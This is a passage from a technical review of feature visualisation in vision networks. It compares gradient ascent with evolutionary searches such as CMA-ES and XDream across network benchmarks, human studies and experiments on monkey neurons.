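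The flaw could also inflate the results of Borowski and colleagues. But it can't fully explain the advantage of photographs, which was still nine points when participants saw one strong example and no weak ones.

Colin and colleagues replaced the choice between two photographs with tasks that can't be solved by elimination. The 377 participants clicked on the part of a new photograph where they expected a feature to be active, or described the feature in words. The features came from six vision transformers. For each feature, participants saw a synthetic image made with MACO, nine photographs and heat maps of the active regions all together, so the results can't show how much the synthetic image contributed. Confidence was a poor guide to understanding. Participants were most confident about the features of DINOv2, but that model had the lowest score in the clicking task and the lowest agreement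 between descriptions.

*VITAL* compares several ways of making synthetic images. Its own method uses gradients to change the image until the activity in several layers has a similar distribution to the activity produced by real reference images, rather than to maximise the activation. For a category, the reference images are photographs of that category, and for an inner unit they are the patches that activate it most. A category image takes about 40 seconds, compared with 23 to 28 for MACO.

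In one study, 58 participants rated how well each picture matched a category name or a set of reference images, and described other pictures without being told the category. VITAL did best on all three tasks. CLIP correctly classified 66.6% of the images VITAL made for ResNet-50 and 12.9% of those MACO made for it, compared with 69.1% of real photographs.

These results show that VITAL makes much more recognisable pictures. They are weaker evidence that it explains units better, because the method starts from photographs of what each unit responds to. For inner units, participants rate a picture by how closely it resembles the image patches that activate the unit most strongly, and VITAL was designed to produce that resemblance.

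*Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes a test of MACO based on the covered-square task. The test compares MACO with the method of Olah and colleagues and with no images at all, but has no condition with photographs. Such a test can show that MACO helps, but not that it helps more than photographs would.

Other researchers replace the human viewer with a model. *From Activation to Intervention* (2026) gives an AI model photographs with heat maps and asks it to infer what a feature responds to. One version adds two reconstructions of each photograph, one with the feature's activation reduced and one with it increased. Using a model makes it practical to test many more features, but its answers need checking against people's. Colin and colleagues report that the results of an earlier automated test, which used perceptual similarity, correlated with human results.

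All the synthetic images in these human studies came from gradient methods, so the studies can't show whether a population-based search would give people more useful images.

### Why a higher activation can come with a less informative image

Suppose a unit adds a score for the shape of a beak to a score for fine texture. In photographs the beak score varies from 0 to 10 and the texture score from 0 to 2, so beaks explain most of the unit's behaviour. A search isn't limited to the textures found in photographs, so it may find an image that scores 1 for the beak and 30 for texture, a total of 31, while the best photograph scores 12. The search has correctly found a stronger image, but someone looking at it would conclude that the unit detects texture.

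Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, deliberately built networks whose visualisations are misleading. They gave one layer of ResNet-50 extra filters that stayed inactive for natural images and became active only when the activation went well beyond the natural range. The pictures for all 512 units in the layer then looked nearly identical, while the network's accuracy on photographs didn't change. The trick depends on the gap between natural and synthetic activations, so a population-based search that finds super stimuli would probably produce misleading pictures too.

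Someone with access to the weights has to build such a network, so Geirhos and colleagues also tested an unaltered GoogLeNet. In each layer, they compared the activity from synthetic category images with the activity from photographs of the same category. In the first two-thirds of the layers, the synthetic images differed from those photographs about as much as photographs of unrelated categories did. The similarity rose only in the last third. They conclude that feature visualisation doesn't explain how networks process natural images. That conclusion is too strong, since people who saw synthetic images predicted responses to photographs well above chance, but the comparison is good evidence that a strong final activation can arise in an unusual way.

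They also proved a limit on what anyone can infer from the extremes. Suppose someone knows only the images that give a unit its highest and lowest activations, and those two values. For neural networks in general, no rule for predicting the unit's activation on other images can guarantee a smaller error than always guessing the midpoint, because another unit can have the same extremes and behave differently everywhere else. If the values are 0 and 10, the guess is 5 and the error can be as large as 5.

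The theorem applies regardless of how the search found the extremes, but it concerns the worst case. A real search also produces many other images with their scores. Xiao and Kreiman point out that an XDream run tests thousands of related images across a wide range of activations, which may reveal more about the unit than the single best image. Saving these images requires no extra evaluations.

Ranking by activation is a fair test of optimisers that search the same image space with the same restrictions, but a poor way to choose between visualisation methods, because weaker regularisation raises the activation. In Görgün and colleagues' tests, MACO and the older Fourier method both optimised images for a high category score, but ResNet-50 assigned the images to the intended category only 29% and 21% of the time, respectively. In the remaining cases, another category must have scored higher.

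### Photographs as a gradient-free method

Finding the photographs in a collection that activate a unit most strongly is also a gradient-free search. It takes one forward pass per photograph, so the amount of computation is known in advance. As in an archive search, each pass gives a score for every unit. Borowski and colleagues took their photographs from ImageNet's validation set of 50,000 images. Scoring the whole set takes as many forward passes of the target network as five standard XDream runs.

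Scoring all 1,431,167 photographs takes about as much computation as 143 XDream runs, or 480 to 720 gradient runs of 1,000 steps. That is a lot of computation for a single unit, but spread over 1,000 units it comes to about 1,431 forward passes each, less than either of those runs. Zimmermann and colleagues reduced the computation by using about half of ImageNet's training set.

In a brain experiment, the animal has to view every photograph, and showing more brings steadily smaller gains. Xiao and Kreiman found that the highest activation grew roughly with the logarithm of the number of photographs. For the goldfish unit, going from 10,000 photographs to the whole collection raised the highest activation by only 32%, from 30.67 to 40.55.

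## What a fixed budget buys: evolutionary optimisers compared with each other and with gradient ascent

An experimenter showing images to a monkey can't do much to raise the limit of roughly 3,000 images, but can choose the optimiser. Wang and Ponce gave 12 gradient-free optimisers 3,000 evaluations each. The best reached five times the average normalised activation of random search, which draws codes at random and keeps the one with the highest activation.

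### Twelve optimisers with default settings

All 12 optimisers came from Nevergrad, a software library for gradient-free optimisation, and searched the same space of 4,096-number codes. The targets were units in five layers of AlexNet and five layers of ResNet50-robust, a deeper network trained to resist adversarial examples. To imitate neurons, Wang and Ponce also ran the searches with random errors added to the scores. The errors had a standard deviation of 20% of the unit's response in the low-noise runs and 50% in the high-noise runs.

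| Optimiser | Average normalised activation | Average time on AlexNet |
|---|---|---|
| CMA-ES | 0.699 | 104.5 s |
| DiagonalCMA | 0.677 | 23.0 s |
| SQPCMA | 0.352 | 118.6 s |
| Two-points differential evolution | 0.340 | 16.8 s |
| NGOpt | 0.328 | 48.8 s |
| Differential evolution | 0.327 | 47.9 s |
| Simple evolution strategy | 0.289 | 16.2 s |
| One-plus-one | 0.181 | 16.8 s |
| RescaledCMA | 0.159 | 107.1 s |
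| TBPSA | 0.139 | 17.5 s |
| Random search | 0.139 | 17.6 s |
| Particle swarm | 0.133 | 435.4 s |

CMA-ES and DiagonalCMA were the top two optimisers in every layer and at every noise level. Their lead was larger in deeper layers, where a random code is less likely to produce a strong response. Without noise, random search scored 0.213 in the earliest ResNet layer and 0.087 in AlexNet's output layer.

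These results rank particular programs with their default settings, not the methods behind them. RescaledCMA belongs to the same family as the best-scoring optimiser but scored hardly better than random search. A default step size that doesn't suit the codes could easily make a good method score badly. CMA-ES and DiagonalCMA also divided their 3,000 evaluations into more generations than the others, which may have helped them.

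The results of this round can't show how much noise impairs the optimisers. In the earliest ResNet layer, the score of CMA-ES appears to rise from 0.478 without noise to 0.809 with high noise, because Wang and Ponce could record only the noisy scores from Nevergrad, and an error that raised a score counted as a higher activation. They corrected this in the second round by recording the true activation of each image.

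### CMA-ES against the genetic algorithm

The second round compared versions of CMA-ES with the genetic algorithm from the earlier monkey experiments. Each optimiser searched for images to activate each of 70 units, ten from each of seven AlexNet layers. It did this five times at each of three noise levels, for a total of 1,050 runs. The table shows the average normalised activation across all seven layers.

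| Optimiser | No noise | Low noise | High noise | All runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic algorithm | 0.370 | 0.341 | 0.289 | 0.333 |
| CMA-ES | 0.724 | 0.512 | 0.406 | 0.547 |
| CholeskyCMA | 0.726 | 0.518 | 0.424 | 0.556 |
| DiagonalCMA | 0.700 | 0.556 | 0.434 | 0.563 |
| SphereCMA | 0.860 | 0.527 | 0.400 | 0.596 |

Wang and Ponce report that "CMA" averaged 166.7% of the genetic algorithm's score. That figure matches the result for CholeskyCMA, while the original CMA-ES averaged about 164%. Over all runs, the original, Cholesky and diagonal versions showed no statistically significant differences. CholeskyCMA's lead over the genetic algorithm shrank as noise increased, from 96% without noise to 52% with low noise and 46% with high noise.

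Without noise, the layers differed as follows:

| Layer | Genetic algorithm | CMA-ES | DiagonalCMA | SphereCMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| conv2 | 0.525 | 0.770 | 0.823 | 0.901 |
| conv3 | 0.443 | 0.793 | 0.812 | 0.886 |
| conv4 | 0.378 | 0.723 | 0.728 | 0.859 |
| conv5 | 0.372 | 0.764 | 0.760 | 0.913 |
| fc6 | 0.244 | 0.577 | 0.519 | 0.766 |
| fc7 | 0.320 | 0.706 | 0.659 | 0.830 |
| fc8 (output) | 0.308 | 0.733 | 0.600 | 0.865 |

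CMA-ES's lead over the genetic algorithm grew in deeper layers, from 47% in conv2 to 138% in fc8. With high noise, the leads were 34% and 40%.

DiagonalCMA did better than CMA-ES in the early layers and worse in the deep ones. Wang and Ponce suggest that this is because early units respond to changes in fewer directions, so the search doesn't need to model those directions precisely. For a unit in fc6 to fc8, the search has to improve along hundreds or thousands of directions together, which a diagonal covariance probably handles poorly.

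The genetic algorithm's deficit depends partly on how it was tested. Wang and Ponce tuned CholeskyCMA but not the genetic algorithm, and they allowed only 3,000 evaluations. In XDream's goldfish example, the activation levelled off only after about 6,000, so a longer run might narrow the gap. Someone limited to 3,000 evaluations still has good reason to prefer a version of CMA-ES, because it won in all seven layers and at all three noise levels.

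### The same contest in monkeys

Wang and Ponce then tested CholeskyCMA against the genetic algorithm on neurons in two monkeys, recording from electrodes in early, middle and late areas of the visual cortex. Each image appeared for 100 milliseconds, then a blank screen for 150 milliseconds. The score was the number of spikes from 50 to 200 milliseconds after the image appeared.

Both optimisers ran at the same time on the same neuron, with their images interleaved, so any change in recording quality during the session would have affected both. If one had run in the morning and the other in the afternoon, electrode drift could have caused a difference between their results.

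In the 12 of 14 experiments where the firing rate rose significantly, CholeskyCMA's final generation averaged a normalised activation of 0.908, compared with 0.628 for the genetic algorithm. This advantage of about 44% is close to the 46% in the high-noise benchmark, which suggests that noisy network units are a reasonable way to test optimisers before using them on neurons.

There were only twelve experiments in two animals, but their paired design makes them fairly strong evidence that CholeskyCMA is better for this purpose. Wang and Ponce tested no other version of CMA-ES in the monkeys, so the results don't show which version is best for neurons. The untested versions include DiagonalCMA, which had the highest average in the noisy benchmarks.

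### Equal evaluations, unequal seconds

The 12-optimiser table also lets us estimate how long CMA-ES spends on its own arithmetic. Random search does almost none, so most of its 17.6 seconds went on running the generator and AlexNet. CMA-ES took 86.9 seconds longer for the same number of images. On ResNet50-robust, random search took 38.5 seconds and CMA-ES 126.1, a difference of 87.6 seconds. The extra time was nearly the same for both networks, as we would expect if it came from the optimiser.

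In the second round's batched runs, DiagonalCMA took 6.6 seconds and full CMA-ES took 97.0 seconds. The generator and AlexNet can therefore account for at most 6.6 seconds of the CMA-ES run, so at least 93% of its time went on the optimiser's own computation. The genetic algorithm took 16.6 seconds, more than twice as long as DiagonalCMA, and produced weaker images.

In the time full CMA-ES takes to run once, an experimenter could run DiagonalCMA 14 times from different starting points and keep the best image. This is usually a better use of computing time when visualising a network unit.

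The optimiser's computing time matters much less when recording from a biological neuron. Showing a generation of 40 images at 250 milliseconds each takes ten seconds, and full CMA-ES would add about 1.3 seconds, or roughly an eighth. Clearly better images would justify that delay, but the benchmarks show no such advantage over the faster versions.

### Why the covariance hardly mattered

CMA-ES barely changed its covariance matrix during a run, because its learning rates are tiny when the code is long. The covariance matrix for a 4,096-dimensional code has about 8.4 million distinct entries, but a run of 3,000 evaluations supplies only 3,000 scores, so faster learning would mostly fit the matrix to chance differences between candidates.

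Something else must therefore explain the success of CMA-ES. Wang and Ponce attribute it to the algorithm's tendency to move along the directions that change the image most, and to its candidates becoming more alike during the run.

This narrowing comes largely from the geometry of a random walk. Each generation adds a step to the mean code, and in 4,096 dimensions most steps are nearly at right angles to the path so far, so the squared length of the code grows steadily. As the code gets longer, the angles between candidates shrink, even if the scores are meaningless. After 75 generations the mean code had an average length of 395 in real searches and 391 in control searches driven only by noise. CMA-ES narrows the search usefully with almost no extra computation, but it does so whether or not the search has found anything.

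SphereCMA narrows the search on purpose instead. Its fixed code length of 300, comparable to the length at the end of a successful run, gives it high-contrast images from the start. Each generation has four steps:

1. Rank the codes by score and average the best half, giving more weight to higher ranks. Rescale this average to a length of 300.
2. Move the centre along the sphere towards the average, but go 1.5 times the distance.
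3. Choose random directions at right angles to the new centre, and place one new code in each direction at an angle μ from the centre.
4. Add the centre itself to the new generation, and reduce μ according to a preset schedule.

If m is the centre and v a random direction, both scaled to a length of 1, a new code is

z = 300 (m cos μ + v sin μ)

Since cos²μ + sin²μ = 1, the new code always has a length of 300. It would be identical to the centre at μ = 0 and orthogonal to it at μ = 90 degrees.

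With an exponential schedule, SphereCMA averaged 0.596 over all runs, about 7% above CholeskyCMA. Without noise, it scored 18% higher than CholeskyCMA on average and scored higher in all seven layers. These results are good evidence that a search doesn't need covariance adaptation in this setting. They don't show which of the changes helped, because SphereCMA also starts with higher contrast and follows a different schedule.

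The schedule matters, since a version in which μ shrinks as an inverse function of time averaged only 0.546, about the same as the original CMA-ES. Wang and Ponce tuned both schedules with a further optimisation procedure, and part of the lead may come from this tuning. With high noise, the exponential version did significantly worse than DiagonalCMA (0.400 against 0.434). Wang and Ponce do not establish why, but one reason may be that a preset schedule keeps narrowing the search even if noise has led it to a poor region. SphereCMA is therefore a better choice for network units than for neurons.

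### XDream's three optimisers

Xiao and Kreiman allowed each search 10,000 evaluations, more than three times as many. They used the genetic algorithm to synthesise images for 100 units in each of four layers of seven networks. In 26 of these 28 layers, the synthesised images activated the units significantly more than the best of over 1.4 million photographs did. The two exceptions were early layers of Inception-v3 and Inception-ResNet-v2.

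They also compared the genetic algorithm with the finite-difference search and natural evolution strategies. The 2020 journal article gives these results:

| Target layer | Without noise | With noise |
|---|---|---|
| CaffeNet conv2 and conv4 | Genetic algorithm best | Genetic algorithm best |
| CaffeNet fc6 | Both alternatives better | Genetic algorithm best |
| CaffeNet fc8 | Both alternatives better | Genetic algorithm and evolution strategies similar |
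| Inception-ResNet-v2 output | Both alternatives better | Genetic algorithm and evolution strategies similar |

The finite-difference search was worse than the genetic algorithm in all five layers when the scores were noisy, and often failed to find a good image.

In the 2019 preprint, by contrast, Xiao and Kreiman found that all three optimisers produced comparable results for noise-free units in the early layers conv2 and conv4. They also found that evolution strategies did about as well as the genetic algorithm for noisy units in fc6, whereas the journal article reports that the genetic algorithm was clearly better.

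The change in the noisy results may come from a different model of noise. The preprint used a unit's raw activation as the average number of spikes. Units in CaffeNet's early layers tend to have larger activations, so they had relatively less noise than units in later layers. The journal article scaled activations so that a good image produced about 20 spikes in every layer. The noise model can't explain the change in the noise-free results, which may reflect different settings. The order of the three optimisers in early layers is therefore less certain than it would appear from the journal article's tiny p-values.

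Twenty spikes give about as much noise as Wang and Ponce's low-noise condition. Xiao and Kreiman also tried five spikes, which raises the random variation to 45% of the response. With 10,000 evaluations, the genetic algorithm still found super stimuli for about half the units in every CaffeNet layer they tested except fc8.

Both research groups found that the genetic algorithm does relatively badly in deep layers without noise, but less so with noise. XDream's comparison didn't include CMA-ES, so the genetic algorithm's wins there don't conflict with its losses to CMA-ES. Together, the two studies suggest starting with CMA-ES and using the genetic algorithm mainly to reproduce earlier work.

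### Comparisons with gradients

None of these benchmarks includes gradient ascent. SphereCMA's normalised activation of 0.860 only shows how it compares with other gradient-free searches, and we can't tell from it whether gradient ascent would reach a much higher activation on the same unit. In Xiao and Kreiman's tests, a finite-difference search, which estimates the gradient from scores, beat the genetic algorithm in deep layers without noise. A search with the exact gradient would probably do at least as well there in the same number of steps.

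Two studies from 2021 directly compare searches with and without gradients, but neither maximises the activation of a unit. *Differentiable Quality Diversity* (Fontaine and Nikolaidis, 2021) searched the codes of StyleGAN, which generates realistic faces, for a varied collection of images. CLIP, which matches images with text, scored how well each face fitted the prompt "Elon Musk with short hair". Its scores on two further prompts, about red hair and blue eyes, determined which of an archive's 40,000 cells the face belonged to. As in MAP-Elites, each cell kept the best image found for its combination of hair and eye colour.

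Their gradient method, CMA-MEGA, combines gradients with population-based search. In each iteration it takes one image and computes three gradients, one for each prompt. It then draws 36 sets of three random weights, uses each set to combine the gradients into a single step, and scores the 36 new images. CMA-ES adjusts the distribution of the weights according to which steps improved the archive. It searches over only three numbers because the gradients already give the directions in which to change the code.

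The strongest gradient-free alternative, CMA-ME, runs CMA-ES on the code itself and also scores 36 images per iteration. CMA-MEGA scores 37 and runs three backward passes. If a backward pass takes as much compute as one or two forward passes, each CMA-MEGA iteration is equivalent to 40 to 43 forward passes, about 11% to 19% more than CMA-ME's 36. The two methods therefore used nearly equal compute for the same number of iterations.

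Each method ran five times for 10,000 iterations. The archive score in the table is the average text-match score (maximum 100) over all cells, counting empty cells as zero. Dividing it by the share of cells filled gives the approximate average score of the images found.

| Method | Uses gradients | Archive score | Cells filled | Average score per filled cell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CMA-MEGA with Adam | Yes | 21.82 | 30.73% | 71.0 |
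| CMA-ME | No | 18.96 | 26.18% | 72.4 |
| MAP-Elites with line mutation | No | 16.54 | 25.73% | 64.3 |
| MAP-Elites | No | 13.88 | 23.15% | 60.0 |
| CMA-MEGA with plain gradient steps | Yes | 5.36 | 8.61% | 62.3 |

The best gradient method beat the best gradient-free one by 15%. It did so by filling more cells, though the average score of its images was slightly lower. The result is therefore weak evidence about which method would find the single highest-scoring image. The method with plain gradient steps came last, far behind the gradient-free searches. Fontaine and Nikolaidis suspect that the text score changes much faster along some directions of the code than along others, which Adam can partly correct for.

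The gradient methods won by much more on problems that involve no images and have 1,000 numbers to optimise. In one of these problems, the best archive score was 75.3 with gradients and 12.2 without. How much a gradient helps thus varies greatly between tasks, and it helped least on the image task.

A high CLIP score for matching the text prompt doesn't guarantee a good face. According to *Covariance Matrix Adaptation MAP-Annealing* (2022), a search on this benchmark can get high scores by moving to latent codes unlike those StyleGAN was trained on. The gradient-free searches did this and filled their archives with poor images. Fontaine and Nikolaidis had the same problem with all their methods after small changes to the settings. The benchmark remains in use, and *Quality-Diversity Optimization as Multi-Objective Optimization* (2026) scores images by how well they match a text prompt.

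*Modern Evolution Strategies for Creativity* (Tian and Ha, 2021) makes the other comparison, using pictures built from transparent triangles instead of an image generator. Ten numbers describe each triangle's corners, colour and transparency. One method, an evolution strategy called PGPE, estimates a gradient from the scores of random changes to these numbers. The other computes exact gradients through a differentiable renderer, a program that draws the triangles and can also run a backward pass.

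With 200 triangles (2,000 parameters), the evolution strategy reproduced a target picture slightly more accurately than the gradient method did. It used large triangles for the background and small ones for details, while the gradient method added textures that the target didn't have. For text prompts scored by CLIP, Tian and Ha compared the pictures only by eye and judged that the evolution strategy produced clearer shapes.

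This shows that a search without gradients can sometimes match one with gradients, even with 2,000 parameters to set. Tian and Ha compared the final pictures without giving both methods the same amount of compute, so the result doesn't show that the evolution strategy needed as little compute. They describe their gradient method for text prompts as only a "reasonably working version", and say that comparing the two approaches in general remains an open problem.

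The choice of gradient-free optimiser again made a large difference. With 50 triangles, PGPE reached 99.62% accuracy, while an older method based on mutation and simulated annealing reached 97.23% and didn't catch up after 56 times as many iterations. Each PGPE iteration scores several candidates, so the older method's advantage in computation may have been smaller than 56-fold.

The objectives in these studies resemble a unit's activation to different degrees. Matching a target picture is the least similar, because every pixel contributes to the score and the ideal result is known in advance. Matching a fixed text prompt is closer, because CLIP compares the image's features with a fixed list of features for the text, much as an output unit applies fixed weights to its inputs. Fontaine and Nikolaidis's test differs from activation maximisation mainly in that they wanted thousands of varied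 images rather than one peak.

Wang and Ponce's 2026 study ran gradient ascent and evolutionary search on network units with the same generators, but it did so to compare the generators. None of the studies discussed here compares the activation the two searches reach on the same units, in the same image space and with the same amount of computation.

### What the evaluations cost in gradient steps

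Without such a test, we can still compare how much compute typical runs use. Suppose gradient ascent takes 500 steps, and each step uses as much compute as two to three forward passes, for a total of 1,000 to 1,500 forward passes. A population-based search with 3,000 evaluations uses two to three times as much compute, and one with 10,000 evaluations uses about seven to ten times as much.

The ratio depends heavily on the number of gradient steps, so the table also includes the 256 steps that Fel and colleagues used and the 2,560 steps in the longest run in *Feature Visualization*.

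| Gradient steps | Forward-pass equivalents | Relative cost of 3,000 evaluations | Relative cost of 10,000 evaluations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 512–768 | 3.9–5.9 times | 13–20 times |
| 500 | 1,000–1,500 | 2–3 times | 6.7–10 times |
| 2,560 | 5,120–7,680 | 0.4–0.6 times | 1.3–2 times |

A short population-based search can therefore use less compute than a long gradient search. This calculation covers only the target network, leaving out the generator and the optimiser's own arithmetic. It also doesn't account for differences in image quality. A search that uses three times as much compute and ends at a lower activation is worse on both measures, but one that reaches a higher activation may be worth the extra compute.

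If both searches use the same generator, including its compute hardly changes the ratios, because both have to run it. If gradient ascent works directly on pixels and the population-based search needs a generator as large as the target, each evaluation takes twice as much compute and every ratio in the table doubles. 3,000 evaluations would then take four to six times as much compute as 500 steps of gradient ascent, and 10,000 would take 13 to 20 times as much.

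For one unit in a small network, these ratios matter little in practice. At DiagonalCMA's 6.6 seconds per run, separate searches for 1,000 AlexNet units would take about 1.8 hours. If the target network were 100 times slower to run, the same job could take a week, and a threefold difference in running time would amount to several days.

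## Visualising targets that give no gradients

When a target has no usable gradient, its cost ratio to gradient ascent no longer matters, and the main advantage of population-based search is that it is more general. "General" can mean several things:

- the search doesn't need the target's weights
- the target doesn't have to be differentiable
- the search tolerates noisy responses
- the objective can be something other than one unit's activation
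- the same settings work on unfamiliar networks

A method that works without the network's weights does not necessarily tolerate noise. XDream's finite-difference search needs no weights, but it often failed when the scores were noisy. Gradient ascent also allows some choice of target, since it can maximise the response of a group of neurons as well as a single one, as Nguyen and colleagues point out.

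### What each level of access allows

What an experimenter can visualise depends on what the target returns for each image.

| What the experimenter gets | Gradient ascent on the target | Population-based search |
|---|---|---|
| Weights and gradients | Any unit | Any unit |
| Internal activations, but no gradients | Not possible | Any unit whose activation the experimenter can read |
| Output probabilities only | Not possible | Output categories only |
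| Labels only | Not possible | Output categories only, with many extra evaluations |

Population-based search doesn't need gradients, but it does need the target unit's activation to score each image. Suppose a company lets customers send photographs to its classifier and returns only a probability for each of 1,000 categories. A search could find an image for "goldfish", but not for the hidden units that contribute to the goldfish score, such as one that responds to curved edges, because their activations are never returned. A neuroscientist has better access in this respect, because an electrode records from a neuron inside the system.

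Xiao and Kreiman suggest using XDream to study the inner workings of models that give no gradients, but this works only if a model's owner provides its internal activations.

Probabilities also contain less information than raw scores. If "goldfish" has a probability of 0.8 and "ostrich" 0.1, their raw scores differ by ln 8, or about 2.08, but the probabilities don't determine either score. The search therefore has to maximise the probability itself. Saturation is less of a problem than for gradient ascent, because CMA-ES uses only the order of the scores and can still rank 0.99999 above 0.9999. But if the interface rounds to two decimal places, both become 1.00 and CMA-ES can't rank them. An interface that returns only the five most likely categories causes a similar problem at the start of the search, when most random images give no score for the chosen category.

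When the target returns only labels, an image either belongs to the category or doesn't. One way to get a finer score is to make 50 slightly altered copies of each image and count how many receive the label. A search of 10,000 images would then take 500,000 evaluations. The search would also have to start from an image that already receives the label or is close to receiving it, because otherwise nearly every count would be zero.

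### Transfer to other networks

XDream's generator was trained on CaffeNet's activity, so it might have worked well only for CaffeNet. Xiao and Kreiman tested this on six other networks. Five were trained on ImageNet, like CaffeNet: ResNet-v2 with 152 layers, ResNet-v2 with 269 layers, Inception-v3, Inception-v4 and Inception-ResNet-v2. The sixth was PlacesCNN, the scene classifier.

Xiao and Kreiman tested about 100 units from each of four layers (early, middle, late and output). Every test used 10,000 evaluations, the same generator and the same 20 starting codes. They also used the same settings for every network, although they had originally chosen those settings using a few output units from four networks.

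XDream's images didn't significantly beat the whole photograph collection in two layers, the early layers of Inception-v3 and Inception-ResNet-v2. In those layers, they didn't significantly beat the best of 10,000 random photographs either (p = 0.2 and 0.09). Xiao and Kreiman found that relative activation was higher in late layers than in early and output layers. One possible reason for the weaker early results is that an early unit responds to a small patch of the image, and a large collection of photographs is likely to contain a nearly ideal patch. This can't be the whole explanation, because XDream did beat the photographs in CaffeNet's early layer.

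These results are strong evidence that one set of settings works for many convolutional networks that classify photographs. They don't cover other kinds of network, and they don't show that population-based search transfers better than gradient ascent, which also works on many different networks. But transfer matters more for a black box, because an experimenter who has only one session with a neuron can't use it to test settings.

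### How much noise the search tolerates

Xiao and Kreiman defined a good image as the expected best of 2,500 random photographs, and their simulated neurons fired about 20 spikes for such an image. A neuron firing 100 times a second would produce 20 spikes in 200 milliseconds.

With this noise, the genetic algorithm's images were significantly better than random photographs in four of the five layers tested. The exception was CaffeNet's output layer. In conv4 and fc6, the algorithm's images were also significantly better than the best photograph in the collection.

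With five spikes instead of 20, the search still found super stimuli for about half the units in most CaffeNet layers. A unit's responses to the same images on two presentations had a correlation of only 0.08, so a single presentation was a very poor measure of how good an image was.

A search can still make progress when some of its comparisons are wrong. Suppose one image produces five spikes on average and another 2.5. If each is shown once, the better image gets the higher count about 77% of the time and the lower count about 13% of the time, and otherwise they tie. With averages of 20 and 10, it gets the higher count about 96% of the time. Over hundreds of generations, correct choices outnumber mistakes even with the lower averages, but the search needs more evaluations to reach the same activation.

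The simulated noise was independent across presentations. A real neuron's average recorded response to the same image may also change during the search, because the neuron can respond less as the session goes on and the electrode can shift.

### Evolving images for neurons in monkeys

Neuroscientists have usually chosen test images by hand, guided by a theory about what a neuron responds to. Wang and Ponce explain that this can fail because a single neuron may respond strongly to pictures of a centipede, a truck and a bridge, which have little in common apart from some feature that nobody thought to test.

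Ponce and colleagues ran 46 experiments on the inferior temporal cortex, a late stage of visual processing, in six macaques. Each search began with 40 colourless textures. Each image appeared for 100 milliseconds, followed by a blank screen for 100 to 200 milliseconds. Its score was the firing rate from 70 to 200 milliseconds after it appeared, minus the background rate. Some electrodes recorded a single neuron and others a small group.

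Each generation also included 40 reference images, mostly photographs of faces, bodies and places. Responses to these images showed whether the neuron's general responsiveness was changing. Including them doubled the number of presentations, so a full run of 250 generations took 20,000 presentations, half of them of synthetic images.

The neurons' responses to the synthetic images rose significantly in 45 of the 46 experiments. The average rise ranged from 25 to 84 spikes a second, depending on the monkey. Responses to the reference images stayed about the same or fell slightly, so a general increase in responsiveness can't explain the result.

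The comparison with natural images is less one-sided. Across 46 experiments, the strongest response to a synthetic image was significantly higher than the strongest response to a reference image in 24, significantly lower in one, and not significantly different in 21. The reference sets contained 108 or 2,550 images, compared with more than 1.4 million photographs in the tests on networks, so they were much easier to beat.

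In the one experiment where natural images evoked a stronger response than synthetic ones, the recording site responded most to photographs of an animal-care worker in a mask and gown. Its response to them was only about four spikes a second higher than its response to the synthetic image, a difference of 3.7% of its maximum rate. The synthetic image somewhat resembled the worker.

Ponce and colleagues also checked whether the synthetic images revealed what the neurons responded to. They looked for photographs that produced activity in AlexNet similar to the activity a synthetic image produced, then measured how the same neurons responded to them. The most similar photographs produced stronger responses than less similar ones, and the synthetic images produced the strongest responses.

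Another check used the primary visual cortex, where neurons respond to edges at particular angles. Ponce and colleagues measured these preferences with striped patterns in a seventh monkey, then compared them with the angles in the part of each synthetic image that the neurons responded to. The average correlation was 0.59, compared with 0.01 when the pairs were shuffled, and the match was significant in five of six experiments. This is good evidence that the search found real preferences, at least in an area where researchers already knew what to expect.

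Some of the synthetic images contained the same patch just right of centre. The patch also appeared in some searches on artificial networks, and Ponce and colleagues identified it as a fault in the generator. Without the searches on artificial networks, an experimenter might have mistaken the patch for something the neurons preferred.

### Why presentations are the scarce resource

At 200 to 300 milliseconds per image, 20,000 presentations take 67 to 100 minutes, even without breaks. In Wang and Ponce's fastest benchmark, a computer took about 2.2 milliseconds to generate an image, score it and update the search. Showing an image to a monkey takes roughly 100 times as long, so a faster computer would hardly shorten the experiment.

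The monkey also has to keep looking at a small spot in the middle of the screen. Ponce and colleagues rewarded the monkeys with a drop of water or juice after every two to seven images, and more often as their motivation fell.

Changes in the recording can also waste presentations. In one experiment, the electrode began picking up a different signal, which made the first 15 generations unusable. Two other experiments lost 17 and 35 generations because spike detection was adjusted. Each generation used 80 presentations, so the largest loss was 2,800, about as many as Wang and Ponce later allowed for an entire search when they compared optimisers.

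### Objectives other than one unit's activation

A population-based search can maximise any quantity that the experimenter can calculate for each image. Ponce and colleagues used the average response across an array of up to 32 recording sites. In three monkeys, maximising this average raised the firing rate at 61%, 93% and 99.5% of the individual sites. Xiao and Kreiman suggest other objectives for brain experiments, such as making nearby neurons fire at the same time or strengthening a particular electrical rhythm.

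Unlike gradient ascent, population-based search does not require us to write the objective as a differentiable function of the image. This matters when the target is an electrical rhythm in a living brain, because nobody knows the function that relates the image to the rhythm.

Tausani, Muratore and colleagues (2025), in *Stretching Beyond the Obvious*, used this freedom to study what a unit ignores. The usual search finds an image that activates a unit strongly but doesn't show how far that image could change before the response fell. Their method, Stretch-and-Squeeze, starts with a reference image x*, usually one that XDream has found for the unit. If f is the unit's activation and r is the activity at an earlier stage of the network, or the pixels themselves, the search for *invariant* images has two objectives:

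maximise ‖r(x) − r(x*)‖ and minimise |f(x) − f(x*)|

The first objective "stretches" the image away from the reference, and the second keeps the unit's response the same. To find adversarial images, the search reverses both objectives and looks for small changes to the image that greatly change the response.

The two objectives conflict, so the search ranks images by comparing them on both objectives instead of combining the two into a single score. Suppose image A is at a distance of 100 from the reference and image B at 80, and each changes the activation by 5. A is better because it is further away for the same change in activation. Image C, at a distance of 60 with a change of only 1, is neither better nor worse than A. The algorithm passes the ranking to CMA-ES, which searches the same 4,096-number codes as XDream.

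The main tests used 77 output units of a ResNet50 trained to resist adversarial examples, with ten images of each kind per unit. The invariant images were at an average distance of 271 from their references, which is a root-mean-square difference of about 0.70 per colour value in a 224 × 224 pixel image with colour values from 0 to 1. They were further from their references than rotated, shifted or rescaled copies were, but changed the activation much less than the most extreme of those copies did.

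The response still fell by an average of 34%, so "invariant" overstates the result. The reference was a synthetic image chosen for its very high activation, and the search could stop when at least 90% of the current images activated the unit as much as the best photograph did. The adversarial images were at an average distance of only 72 and lowered the activation by 111%, which means it usually fell below zero.

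When the search stretched the pixels, mainly brightness and contrast changed. Stretching a middle layer changed texture and colour, and stretching a deep layer tended to change the viewpoint or the number of objects.

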